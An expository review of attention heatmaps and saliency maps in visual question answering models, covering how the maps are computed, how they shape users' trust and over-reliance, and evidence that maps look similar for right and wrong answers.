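# Attention Heatmaps, Misplaced Trust, and Users' Mental Models of AI Systems

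## Attention maps, mental models, and two ways of being misled

Many artificial intelligence (AI) systems that work with images or text can show a heatmap beside their answer, a coloured overlay on the parts of the input that most influenced the answer. Developers present heatmaps as explanations, hoping that users will learn from them when to believe or doubt a system. Since at least 2016, researchers have been testing whether this works, and their results conflict.

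Ray, Cogswell and colleagues (2021), in *Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions*, describe a system that was given a photograph of a dump truck and asked, "What kind of truck is this?" Its heatmap was brightest over the truck, where a person would also look, but it answered "pickup". Someone who saw only the photograph, the question and the heatmap would have had good reason to expect a correct answer. Ray and colleagues found that heatmaps like this one did not make users better at predicting mistakes.

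The system was doing visual question answering (VQA), which means answering a written question about an image. In *VQA*, Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) proposed the task and released about 250,000 images, 760,000 questions and ten million answers. The questions are open-ended and can concern any part of an image, but many of the answers are only a few words long, so a program can mark them. This makes VQA convenient for experiments on explanations, because researchers know from the start which of the system's answers were wrong.

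### From scores to an overlay

An attention map is a heatmap of the weights that a model's attention layers gave to each part of the input. For example, *Stacked Attention Networks for Image Question Answering* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2015) describes an early visual question answering (VQA) model that divides a picture of 448 by 448 pixels into a grid of 14 by 14 regions. One network turns each region into a list of numbers, its features, and another turns the question into a list of the same length. A small layer then scores each region by comparing it with the question.

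A function named softmax then raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. The resulting weights are positive and add up to 1. The model multiplies each region's features by the region's weight, sums them into one list, adds the question, and picks an answer from the result. Yang and colleagues got their best results by running the attention step twice. To draw the map, they enlarged the 14 by 14 grid of weights to the size of the photograph and smoothed it.

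Suppose a picture has only four regions, with scores of 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and 0.5:

| Region | Score | e to the power of the score | Weight | Brightness after stretching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck | 2.0 | 7.39 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| Road | 1.0 | 2.72 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Trees | 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.12 | 0 |
| Sky | 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.12 | 0 |

The values in the last column are stretched so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1, as is often done before colouring a map, for example in *WISH* (Wahba, Iyengar and colleagues, 2026). Stretching hides how much the original weights differed. Weights of 0.26, 0.25, 0.245 and 0.245, which are nearly equal, would also give a fully bright truck on a mostly dark picture.

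The weight of 0.55 measures how much the truck's features contributed to the blend, not what those features encode. The image network may already have lost whatever distinguishes a dump truck from a pickup, or the answering stage may go wrong afterwards, and the map would be the same in either case.

Yang and colleagues examined 100 of their model's mistakes by hand. In 22 of them, the model attended to the wrong region. In 42, it attended to the right region but still answered incorrectly, as with the truck. Of the other 36, 31 were defensible answers ("vase" where the dataset had "pot"), and five were errors in the dataset itself. Such cases can distort experiments with people, because a participant who sensibly accepts "vase" may be recorded as having believed a wrong answer. The pattern also appears in later models. *MLLMs Know Where to Look* (2025) reports that in several later models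 that combine vision with language, attention to the correct region was about equally strong for right and wrong answers.

### Many layers, many heads, and Grad-CAM

Yang's model had one or two attention layers, so there was little doubt about which weights to draw. Transformers, the design behind most current systems, have many layers, each with several attention heads that compute separate weights side by side. The model in the truck case was small, with four layers of twelve heads each. Its input was 115 items (49 image regions, 36 detected objects and 30 slots for words), and every head computed a weight from each item to every other. To produce a single map, Ray and colleagues averaged the weights on the image regions over all the heads of the last layer. They chose that layer by inspecting maps by eye. They describe this as common practice, but it favours maps that look sensible.

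Other researchers choose layers and heads differently. *Focus on What Matters* (2025), which studies medical models, averages over every layer and head. *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* (2026) gives examples in which the average over all heads was concentrated on the object in question. The average over 20 selected heads was also concentrated there, and most of the concentration disappeared when those 20 were left out. The image and model stayed the same throughout. Wahba and colleagues select heads separately for each word a model produces. For the word "sheep" in one caption, their method kept 71 of the model's 1,024 heads.

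In many models, a few image regions, called attention sinks, absorb a great deal of raw attention whatever the question is. Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, found that sinks took between a quarter and four fifths of all the attention on the image in seven of the ten vision-language models they examined. In four of those seven, an edit that removed the sinks changed accuracy by at most three percentage points, so the brightest spots on the unedited maps were places that hardly affected the answer. The other three, all from the Gemma-4 family, did use their sinks. In one model, Qwen3-VL-8B, the most attended region almost never lay on the object in question before the edit, but did so 47% of the time afterward.

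A saliency map is a heatmap computed after the fact, of the input regions that most affected an output. The best-known method is Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*. It needs no attention layers. It starts from one possible answer and the score that the model gave it, and works back to the last layer of the image network that still has a spatial layout. That layer holds a stack of grids, each of which responds to a different visual pattern. For each grid, Grad-CAM calculates how much the answer's score would rise if the grid's values rose slightly, and averages this over all positions. The average becomes the grid's weight:

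weight of grid k = average over positions of (change in the answer's score ÷ change in grid k)

map = the weighted sum of all the grids, with negative values set to zero

A Grad-CAM map is therefore specific to one answer, and it can be produced even for an answer the model did not give. Selvaraju and colleagues asked a VQA model for the colour of a fire hydrant. The map for "red" covered the hydrant's red lower part, the map for "yellow" its yellow cap, and the map for "yellow and red" the whole hydrant. A model computes an attention map like the one for the truck before it chooses an answer, and the map is the same for every possible answer. Answer-specific maps can mislead in a different way, because a map for a wrong answer shows the evidence for that answer. After looking at Grad-CAM maps for an image classifier's errors, Selvaraju and colleagues remarked that the errors came to seem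 justifiable.

### Mental models, faithfulness and plausibility

How people interpret a heatmap depends on what they already believe about the system. A mental model is a person's working beliefs about how a system behaves, used to predict when it will succeed or fail. *Some Observations on Mental Models*, a 1983 book chapter by the cognitive scientist Donald Norman, observed that people form these models by using a thing, and that the models need not be accurate so long as they work. Norman found them to be incomplete, unstable and prone to confusion between similar devices. People who had used several kinds of calculator would press the clear button repeatedly before every problem, even on machines that did not need clearing. This took little effort and spared them from remembering which machine was which. "The map is on the right object, so the answer is probably right" would be a similar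 rule, and it would seldom mislead people if the system is usually right.

The faithfulness of an explanation is easy to confuse with its plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning, and plausibility as how convincing it is to people. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that an explanation can be plausible whether or not the model was correct.

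Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its output is right and random punctuation marks when its output is wrong. The highlights would soon help users judge whether an output is right, although they have nothing to do with how the system reached its decision. An experiment in which heatmaps improve people's judgement is therefore not evidence that the heatmaps are faithful. Conversely, the truck map may have recorded the attention weights exactly and still led users to the wrong conclusion. Wahba and colleagues note that researchers still dispute how far attention weights reflect the inputs that drive a prediction. Nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly, so researchers rely on indirect tests of faithfulness, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, points out that the results of those tests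 can vary from one task or model to another.

### Sensitivity and acceptance tendency

Over-reliance means accepting a system's output when it is wrong. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) distinguish it from under-reliance, which means rejecting correct advice, and distinguish both from trust, which is an attitude. A person who distrusts a system may still have to follow its output.

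A count of wrong answers accepted does not reveal why people accepted them. Perhaps right and wrong answers looked alike to them. Perhaps they were inclined to agree with the system whatever it produced. Signal detection theory, a method from the psychology of perception, separates the two. Sensitivity is how well a person tells right answers from wrong ones, apart from any general leaning. Its usual index is d′ ("d-prime"):

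d′ = z(share of right answers called right) − z(share of wrong answers called right)

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A d′ of zero means that the person cannot tell at all when the system is right and when it is wrong. The index c measures acceptance tendency, the general leaning towards calling the system right, and equals minus one half of the sum of the same two z values. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applies both measures to people who receive advice from AI; on its scale, a negative c means a leaning towards acceptance.

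Here is an invented example, in which one group sees heatmaps and another does not:

| Group | Right answers called right | Wrong answers called right | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without maps | 70% | 50% | 0.52 | −0.26 |
| With maps | 78% | 60% | 0.52 | −0.51 |

The maps misled people by making them more likely to accept the system's answers, whether right or wrong. People who saw the maps believed ten more of every hundred wrong answers and were no better at telling which answers were wrong. Overall accuracy would hide this. If half of the system's answers are right, people judge 60% of them correctly without the maps and 59% with them, which looks like no effect. If four fifths are right, accuracy rises from 66% without the maps to 70% with them, so the maps would appear to help if accuracy were the only measure reported.

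Maps can also mislead without changing either index. People may make the same judgements as before but feel better informed, and someone who feels they have checked an answer may not check it properly. To detect this, a study must both score people's judgements and measure how well they think they understand the system.

Some acceptance of wrong answers is reasonable. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) treats over-reliance as a threshold for acceptance that is too lenient for the stakes, and derives the best threshold from how often statements are true and how bad each kind of error is. On that view, a person who accepts nearly everything from a very reliable system is not over-relying when nothing important is at stake, even though a count of wrong answers accepted would suggest it. Small experiments can produce acceptance rates of 0% or 100%, where z is infinite,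 so the paper adds one half to the number accepted and one to the total. Ten out of ten then becomes 10.5 out of 11, or about 95%.

People often rely too little on AI advice. Across ten datasets, Berger and colleagues found that people adopted correct AI advice only 34% of the time when it contradicted their own judgement. Four of the datasets also included explanations, some of them heatmaps, but the explanations did not clearly change sensitivity or acceptance tendency overall.

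### Predicting success and judging an answer

What an experiment can detect depends on what participants see. In failure prediction, they see the image, the question and perhaps a heatmap, but not the system's answer, and predict whether that answer will be correct. Ray and colleagues used this task, and *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation* (Mohseni, Zarei and Ragan, 2020) lists it among the ways to measure a mental model. Participants have little to judge by except the map and the difficulty of the question, so any effect of the map has a good chance of showing. But because they have no answer to accept, the results concern what people expect of a system. Any conclusion about over-reliance has to be inferred from those expectations.

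In the other common task, participants see the answer and decide whether it is right or whether to adopt it. This is closer to ordinary use, but it also lets people check the answer themselves. Anyone who knows trucks can see that "pickup" is wrong without a map. If a heatmap makes no difference here, it may be because nobody needed it. *Towards Self-Explainable Document Visual Question Answering with Chain-of-Explanation Predictions* (2026) reports that people who judged a system's answers about documents with the help of heatmaps reliably told correct answers from incorrect ones. That is compatible with the failure of the truck maps, since the participants had a different task.

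When participants see the AI's advice also matters. In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants decided alone first and could revise their decision after seeing the advice. This lets researchers see whether the advice changed anyone's mind, but people who have already committed to a decision may be harder to sway than people who see the advice from the start.

An experiment's choice of items limits what it can find. Selvaraju and colleagues showed 54 online workers maps from two image classifiers, one more accurate than the other, and asked which seemed more reliable. The workers favoured the more accurate classifier, with an average score of 1.27 on a scale from −2 to 2. The researchers used only correct predictions because they wanted to compare the maps, not the answers. The study therefore cannot show whether the same maps would have made wrong predictions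 more believable. Testing that would require wrong predictions and a comparison group that judges the same items without maps.

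## Why a sensible-looking map can be taken as a sign of a right answer

Anyone who sees the truck map and expects a correct answer is treating the map as evidence. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of studies of saliency maps, reports, among other biases, that people tend to infer that the AI is correct when a map highlights informative areas. How good this inference is depends mostly on how often wrong answers come with maps that look just as sensible, which users rarely find out.

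### What the evidence is worth

The relevance of a heatmap is how closely it matches the regions people look at to answer the same question. For simplicity, call each map either relevant or irrelevant. Suppose that a system answers 60% of questions correctly, and that a relevant map appears with 80% of its right answers and 78% of its wrong ones. These are invented figures, but the small gap is realistic, as the findings of *MLLMs Know Where to Look* suggest. A thousand questions then divide as follows:

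| | Relevant map | Irrelevant map | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 480 | 120 | 600 |
| Wrong answers | 312 | 88 | 400 |
| Share right | 61% | 58% | 60% |

Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis in the light of new evidence, leads to the same result:

P(right, given a relevant map) = (0.60 × 0.80) ÷ (0.60 × 0.80 + 0.40 × 0.78) = 0.48 ÷ 0.792 ≈ 0.61

Without the map, a user should be 60% confident, so a relevant map justifies one extra percentage point.

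A user who knows the first two figures but assumes that only 30% of wrong answers have relevant maps, rather than 78%, will be 80% confident in an answer with a relevant map (0.48 ÷ 0.60). If the map is irrelevant, the user will be 30% confident (0.12 ÷ 0.40), although the correct figure from the table is 58%. The false assumption therefore causes over-trust when the map is relevant and under-trust when it is irrelevant.

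Over-trust is more frequent than under-trust because 79% of the maps are relevant. Out of a thousand answers, a user who accepts every answer that seems more likely right than wrong accepts 312 wrong answers and rejects 120 right ones, so they judge 568 correctly. They would have judged 600 correctly by ignoring the maps and accepting everything. A user who does not know the system's accuracy may make a larger error. If they expect relevant maps with 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, and then see them with 79% of all answers, they should conclude that the system is right about 98% of the time.

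Experience could correct this assumption if users learn which answers were wrong, but even seeing the mistakes may not be enough. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) showed people 40 photographs of cats and dogs with labels from a simulated classifier, which was right 95% of the time for some participants and 70% for others. Some participants saw highlights that the researchers had drawn over features such as eyes and ears, others saw meaningless highlights over the background or nondescript fur, and the rest saw none. Everyone could check each label at a glance, yet people who saw the meaningless highlights significantly underestimated the classifier's accuracy. This resembles the under-trust in the example, although it concerns the whole system rather than a single answer.

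### Comparing the map with one's own

Bayes' rule does not explain why anyone would assume 30%. As an assumption about people it may be quite reasonable, since a colleague who points to the right part of a picture usually knows the answer. Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, propose that people do understand AI systems in the way they understand other people. They begin by expecting the system to reach the conclusion they would reach themselves, which the researchers call belief projection. When a saliency map appears, they compare it with the map they would have drawn to justify each possible answer, and they shift towards the answer whose imagined map it resembles. For each candidate label c:

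belief that the AI chose c = (prior belief in c × fit of the map to c) ÷ (the same product summed over all candidates)

fit = λ × e^(−λ × (1 − similarity))

The similarity is the sum of the pixel-by-pixel products of the AI's map and the person's map, divided by the square root of each map's sum of squares. The result is 1 for identical patterns and 0 for maps that do not overlap. The constant λ sets how fast the fit falls as the maps diverge. The exponential curve comes from the psychologist Roger Shepard, who found that people generalise from one thing to another less as the two become less alike.

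*Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (Yang, Vong and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a photograph of a barn that an AI classified as a flagpole. The saliency map gave more weight to the barn's weathervane than to the building. A viewer might at first be 80% sure that the AI chose "barn". Suppose the map has a similarity of 0.4 to what they would draw for "barn" and 0.9 to what they would draw for "flagpole". If λ, which sets how strongly similarity affects belief, is 5, the viewer's belief in "barn" drops to about 25%.

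In the truck example, by contrast, a person marking the evidence for "dump truck" and then for "pickup" would outline the same vehicle twice. The map fits both labels equally well, so it gives the viewer no reason to favor either one more than before. A relevant map can still raise confidence somewhat by ruling out mistakes whose evidence would lie elsewhere in the picture. But much of the misplaced confidence was there before the map appeared, and the map gave the viewer no reason to reconsider. The theory therefore implies that heatmaps help viewers notice a mistake mainly when the evidence for the wrong answer is in a different place from the evidence for the right one.

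Yang, Folke and Shafto tested the theory with 89 photographs. An image classifier had got 30 right and 59 wrong. For each photograph, participants guessed whether the AI had chosen the true label or a wrong one. When the AI had made a mistake, the wrong label shown was the one it had chosen. Forty-one people saw only the photographs, and 46 also saw saliency maps. To supply the imagined maps, another 137 people outlined the regions that mattered for one label or the other.

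Without maps, participants expected the AI to be right 73% of the time, although it had classified only a third of the photographs correctly. When the AI was wrong, maps raised the share of correct guesses about whether it was right from about 33% to 47%, still slightly worse than a coin toss. When it was right, the share slipped from about 86% to 83%. The researchers describe the explanations as more helpful when the AI was wrong because predictions improved; participants did not rate the maps.

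Choosing the true label means expecting the AI to be right, so the percentages can be converted into signal detection measures. The maps made people better at telling when the AI was right (sensitivity, d′, rose from roughly 0.6 to 0.9) and less inclined to assume it was (bias, c, moved from about −0.8 to −0.5). Whether that helps overall depends on how often the AI fails. Here the share of correct guesses rose from 51% to 59%, but if the AI were right nine times out of ten, the same percentages would give 81% without maps and 79% with them.

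The theory's predictions for individual photographs correlated strongly with what participants said (0.86). Part of that correlation is expected, because the theory's prior beliefs come from the group without maps. The theory also predicted better than a version that leaves out the maps, which is a fairer test. Its average squared error was lower by 0.014 (95% interval 0.004 to 0.024). However, different people drew the imagined maps and made the guesses, so the result concerns group averages and does not show that any individual made the comparison.

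The 73% is also ambiguous, because participants may have expected the AI to agree with them or simply thought that AI is good at recognising pictures. The earlier experiments by Yang, Vong and colleagues, with 631 people, help a little to separate these explanations. The more familiar the categories in a picture were, the more people expected the AI to get it right, and saliency maps weakened this tendency. Uniform faith in AI would not produce this pattern, but neither would people need to expect agreement to show it, since they might just think that easy pictures are easy for machines too.

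Some projection is necessary, because an explanation computed from a model alone cannot reveal the model's mistakes to someone with no knowledge of the task. *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) proves this, assuming that the prediction is the best the model can offer. Once such a person has seen the prediction, an explanation from the same model gives them no further information about the right answer. An alien who knows no human language, for example, could learn that a model associates the word "basketball" with sport, but not whether that association is correct.

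People catch mistakes by using their own knowledge, which Chen and colleagues divide into relevance (which parts of the input should matter) and mechanism (how those parts should affect the answer). A heatmap lets people check only relevance, and the truck map passes that check.

### Plausible but unfaithful maps

The accounts so far are based on the assumption that a map accurately shows what the model used. Jacovi and Goldberg worry about maps that don't, and imagine a judge who receives a prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's real reasoning. If the explanation were faithful, the judge could notice a bad reason and object. If it were implausible, the judge would at least be wary. They suggest that the worst case may be an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful, because it neither reveals a bad reason nor makes the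 judge wary.

A person judging the map is also unlikely to investigate further. *Sensible AI* (2022) draws on the organisational theorist Karl Weick, who argued that people making sense of a situation need a good story more than an accurate one. The paper's example is a radiologist who accepts a plausible reading of a saliency map when the model is relying on a spurious correlation.

*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* describes how a system might come to produce such explanations if developers train it to highlight the words a person would highlight in a film review. Suppose a reviewer found a film about the history of Iran interesting and was disappointed only by its length. The system classifies the review as negative because of the word "Iran", but it highlights "disappointed", since people seldom give a country's name as their reason. A reader would then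 mistake the system's prejudice for an innocent error. The paper concludes that pursuing plausibility is an ethical issue, because people read an explanation to understand the decision, not to be persuaded that it is correct.

Researchers often score highlights by how closely they resemble highlights drawn by people. A developer who optimises that score may make maps more relevant for right and wrong answers alike. If every map became relevant, the maps would carry no information about correctness, but the user in the Bayes example who assumes 30% would still be 80% confident in every answer.

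Jacovi and Goldberg argue from imagined cases, so they establish a danger but not how often it occurs. The error they describe also differs from the one in the truck case, where the viewer was mistaken about the answer. Their judge is mistaken about the model's reasons, and the prediction may be correct. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) draws the same distinction for language models that explain their own answers. An experiment that measures only whether people spot wrong answers would miss the judge's error.

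### Confirmation bias and mere presence

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek or interpret evidence so that it supports what one already believes. On this account, a map has little effect on whether people believe an answer, because those who already think the answer is right find the map convincing, and those who think it is wrong find fault with the map or ignore it.

Researchers use the term "confirmation bias" loosely. *HIVE* (2021), which sets out a method for testing visual explanations on people, applies it to participants' tendency to believe predictions that came with explanations, even when the predictions were wrong. But the researchers had removed the class names to keep prior knowledge out of the experiment, so participants had little belief to confirm, and "acceptance tendency" seems a better description.

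*Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024) uses the term "explanation confirmation bias" for the tendency to approve of a saliency map because it highlights the words one would have highlighted oneself. The researchers noticed this bias in themselves while preparing their study. In the belief-projection theory, people make nearly the same comparison but use it to guess what the AI chose rather than to judge the map, and they may guess that the AI is wrong.

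*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) reports that people's agreement with a language model's verdict influenced their trust more than anything else, even when the reasoning contained flaws. However, the same people rated both their agreement and their trust, so either could have influenced the other.

The content of an explanation may hardly matter. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) found that irrelevant information about a model made people agree with it more and trust it more. Eiband, Buschek and colleagues compared real explanations from a nutrition adviser with empty ones and found similar levels of trust. With only 30 people in three groups, their experiment could easily have missed a difference.

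### Telling the accounts apart

The accounts make different predictions about three changes that an experimenter could make:

| Account | Same answer, irrelevant map instead of a relevant one | Answer hidden | People learn how often wrong answers have relevant maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| False assumption about maps | Confidence drops | Map still matters | Effect nearly vanishes |
| Belief projection | Confidence drops if the map fits a wrong answer better | Map still matters | No clear prediction |
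| Confirmation bias | Little change among people who already agree | Map matters less | Effect persists |
| Mere presence | No change | Any map raises confidence | Effect persists |

Failure prediction works as the second test because participants never see an answer they might want to confirm. The third test requires only a group that learns the true frequencies beforehand.

Chen and colleagues ran a version of the first test with named factors instead of a heatmap. Participants judged from a person's age and education whether that person earned more than $50,000. They also saw a simulated AI's prediction and the factor it had supposedly relied on. The analysis covered 70 people who had said beforehand that education matters more than age and that income rises with both. When the prediction fit those beliefs, they agreed with it 91% of the time if the AI highlighted education and 84% if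 it highlighted age. The predictions were identical, so the mere presence of an explanation cannot account for the gap.

When the prediction contradicted participants' expectations, though, agreement fell to between 22% and 25% whichever factor the AI highlighted, so the AI's conclusion mattered far more than its explanation. Confirmation bias would produce this result, but so would reasonable confidence in one's own judgement. A separate group saw the factors only as "A" and "B" and so could not check them against anything. Overall agreement in that group was 71%, compared with 54% among people who saw the names.

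*Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) describes a study in which 26 participants predicted incomes or occupations, first alone and then with an AI's help, thinking aloud in the second round. When the explanations were bar charts or highlighted words, participants who had been right alone switched to a wrong AI prediction in 18 cases. In eight of these, the participant admitted to having little idea and deferred to the AI. In six, the participant found the explanation agreeable. In the other four, the participant disagreed with the explanation but followed the AI anyway. Only the six cases fit the idea that a sensible-looking explanation persuades people, and even in those the participant might have followed the AI without an explanation, since the study never showed predictions alone.

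A larger experiment suggests that people can't be relied on to spot an AI's mistakes by comparing its explanations with their own views. In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026) had 218 people rate six job applicants with the help of an AI whose scores for three of them were 40% too low. Participants who received explanations stayed closer to the wrong scores. They were also no more likely to feel that the AI had violated their expectations, as they should have been if they were checking the explanations against their own reading of the applicants' CVs.

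## What measurements of the maps show about wrong answers and about the model's reasoning

Researchers don't need study participants to measure how often a model's wrong answers come with relevant maps. They need questions with known answers, images in which someone has marked the region that holds each answer, and access to the model's attention weights. The last requirement limits the evidence to models anyone can download, which are mostly smaller than the leading commercial systems.

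### The right region and the wrong answer

*MLLMs Know Where to Look* examined four vision-language models from 2023 (BLIP-2, InstructBLIP, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL) on TextVQA, a dataset of questions about writing in photographs, such as the words on a sign. A box marks the place where each answer appears. To discount attention sinks, the researchers ran each model twice on every image, once with the question and once with an instruction to describe the image in general. They divided the first map by the second, position by position, and called the result relative attention. Then they compared the marked box with other boxes:

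attention ratio = relative attention inside the answer's box ÷ average relative attention inside boxes of the same size

A ratio of 1 would mean that the model attended to the answer no more than to anywhere else. In most layers of all four models, the ratio was well above 1, and it was about as high for wrong answers as for right ones. These maps are cleaner than plain attention maps, which include attention that has nothing to do with the question.

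In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in several model families. They used VisualCoT, a set of questions about images in which people have marked the evidence. Early layers attended mostly to the text of the question. Deeper layers attended more to the marked evidence than to the rest of the image, whether the answer was right or wrong.

To measure how well a layer's attention picks out the evidence, Liu and colleagues calculated the probability that a random patch of evidence receives more attention than a random patch from elsewhere, which would be 50% by chance. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the average over all layers was 84%, and the best four layers averaged 92%. In Gemma-3-4B, the figures were 65% and 80%. How relevant a map looks therefore depends a good deal on which layers the developer draws.

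In *R³Sieve*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed count of errors. They tested four models from the Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 series on V\*Bench, a set of 191 questions about small objects in large images. They counted an object as covered if at least half of it lay in the most attended tenth of the image, it received at least twice the average attention, and the whole image received at least 1% of the model's attention. The models gave 171 wrong answers in total. In 144 of these (84%), every marked object was covered in at least one layer. The share ranged from 80% to 94% across models.

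This test is lenient, because a model with 36 layers has 36 chances to pass it. Relations between two objects were also harder. Where both objects were marked, the models covered both in 41 of 56 wrong answers (73%).

Finding out whether maps differ between right and wrong answers requires comparing both, since a count of errors alone leaves open that the maps for right answers might be even better. *Rethinking Latent Visual Reasoning* (2026) plots both, comparing attention from the answer's words to the marked region with attention to background areas of the same size. The curves for right and wrong answers were close across layers, and the curve for wrong answers was sometimes higher. Results were similar for the older model that Ray and colleagues studied, with an average relevance of 0.32 for right answers and 0.31 for wrong ones.

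*Mind's Eye* (Sinha, Kanade and colleagues, 2026) reports a related gap for 800 visual puzzles, such as choosing the picture that shows a shape after rotation. The best models got fewer than half right, whereas people averaged 80%. Sinha and colleagues analyzed the models' attention and concluded that models could locate the regions relevant to the answer but could not reason reliably about them.

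A user might also judge a map by how concentrated it is. Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, tested whether concentration predicts correctness in LLaVA-1.5, PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL. For 3,090 items, they calculated how evenly attention was spread over the image and how many separate bright areas the map contained. The correlations with correctness were −0.012 and 0.001, and the 95% intervals excluded any correlation stronger than 0.05 in either direction.

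Mann and colleagues present this as a test of the belief that an answer is trustworthy when attention is concentrated on the relevant region. But their two measures capture only how concentrated attention is, so a sharp map of the wrong object scores the same as a sharp map of the right one. They also caution that attention may be more closely related to correctness in larger closed models, though nobody outside the companies can check this.

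### Differences that a heatmap does not display

Some measurements do differ between right and wrong answers. In *Large Vision–Language Models Get Lost in Attention*, Xi, Tian and colleagues (2026) linked two image patches whenever the attention score between them was at least 0.1, then calculated the share of links that involved regions relevant to the question. The share was 13.1% when the model was right and 4.2% when it was wrong.

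*DyCo-RL* (2026) compared correct and erroneous words at the same position in a model's output. For words that depended on the image, the share of attention on the image relative to the text was 0.13 higher on average when the word was correct.

An ordinary user would see neither difference. A heatmap usually shows attention from the question or the answer to the image, so it leaves out the links between patches. Stretching also hides the total, so a model that gave the image half of its attention can produce the same picture as one that gave it a twentieth.

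Attention also contains some information about correctness that no one could see in a heatmap. Mann and colleagues trained a classifier on the attention in all 32 layers of LLaVA-1.5 to predict whether an answer was right. Given one right and one wrong answer, it ranked the right one higher about 73% of the time. A classifier trained on a single layer's hidden state, the list of numbers the model passes from one layer to the next, did so 96% of the time.

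The maps look alike for right and wrong answers in several models and datasets, but not in all. For the document-reading system whose answers people judged reliably, the maps differ when the system is wrong.

### What happens after the model attends

As in the truck example, a heatmap shows the attention weights but not the features they blend. A feed-forward layer then transforms the blend at each position, and a transformer repeats these two steps dozens of times before it produces a word. An answer can therefore go wrong at many points that the map does not show.

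Sometimes the necessary detail never reaches the attention layers. One model in *MLLMs Know Where to Look* was asked to read a sign that said "moma" and answered "ama", which suggests it had found the sign but could not make out the letters. To test this explanation, the researchers cropped the region around the answer, enlarged it and gave it to the model along with the original image. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, where "small" means the answer filled less than 0.5% of the image and "large" means at least 5%.

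| Model | Small, image only | Small, with enlargement | Large, image only | Large, with enlargement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 12 | 56 | 36 | 46 |
| InstructBLIP | 22 | 70 | 45 | 53 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 39 | 70 | 51 | 57 |
| Qwen-VL | 56 | 70 | 69 | 71 |
| GPT-4o | 66 | 76 | 69 | 72 |

The enlargement helped most where the writing was smallest. It also showed the model where to look, so the table alone cannot establish whether the model had failed to make out small details or had looked in the wrong place. The attention ratios favour the first explanation, as does a further experiment that used the model's own relative attention to choose what to enlarge. This raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on V\*Bench from 42% to 62%, which indicates that the model had often attended to the right place without getting enough detail from it.

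Liu and colleagues tried something similar by darkening the parts of an image to which the deeper layers paid little attention. The share of exactly correct answers rose by between 4.6 and 6.5 percentage points for the four models that used their own maps. The largest gain, 11.1 points, was for LLaVA-NeXT-7B, which for technical reasons used a map from a different model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. That gain shows that a good map helps, but not that LLaVA-NeXT had attended to the right place. Liu and colleagues also changed the instructions to the models, which may account for part of the improvement.

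In other cases the model picks up the relevant detail, but something else outweighs it. In one example from Liu and colleagues, an image contained the word "Logitech", the name of a computer accessory maker, and the model gave an answer involving a "nano receiver", even though its deeper layers had attended to the correct evidence. The researchers suspect that the two terms appear together so often in the training text that the association overrode the image.

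The order of multiple-choice options can also change a model's answer. When Cao and colleagues reversed the order for Qwen3-VL-4B, 19% of its answers on V\*Bench changed, as did 46% on a benchmark with much larger images. Even when the model received enlarged views of the correct objects, different orders changed its answers to 16 of the 191 questions. A heatmap covers only the image, so it cannot show the effect of option order.

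Mann and colleagues traced one mistake through the layers of PaliGemma. The model was asked whether a dog was wearing a collar, and it wrongly answered "no" while its attention formed a single tight spot. They converted the hidden state at each layer into a provisional answer and found that support for "yes" grew over roughly the first ten layers, before "no" overtook it at layer 14. The attention map showed no sign of this reversal.

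### Is attention an explanation?

Even if a map carries no information about correctness, it might still be faithful, because the model may have used the bright region and then drawn the wrong conclusion from it. In a well-known dispute in 2019, researchers disagreed about whether attention weights show what a model used, but that dispute concerned text rather than images.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied networks that read a text in sequence, weighted its words with a single attention layer and then made a prediction, such as whether a film review was positive. They reasoned that if the weights explained the prediction, different weights should lead to a different prediction, and the weights should agree with other measures of each word's importance. They measured importance by how much the prediction changed when a word's features shifted slightly and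 when the word was left out. The attention weights generally agreed only weakly with these measures.

To test the other requirement, Jain and Wallace shuffled the weights at random. They also searched for weights that were as different as possible from the originals but left the prediction almost unchanged, and they often found them. For one negative review, the original weights were highest on the word "waste" and the substitutes were highest on words that expressed no opinion, but the prediction was the same.

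An invented example shows how this can happen. Before the network applies attention, it mixes each word's features with those of its neighbours. Suppose a review contains the phrase "waste of time", and after this mixing the features for "waste" carry a negative signal of 0.80 and those for "time" carry 0.76. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give a blend of 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.76 = 0.796. Swapping the weights gives 0.764. One heatmap would highlight "waste" and the other "time", but the network would call the review negative both times.

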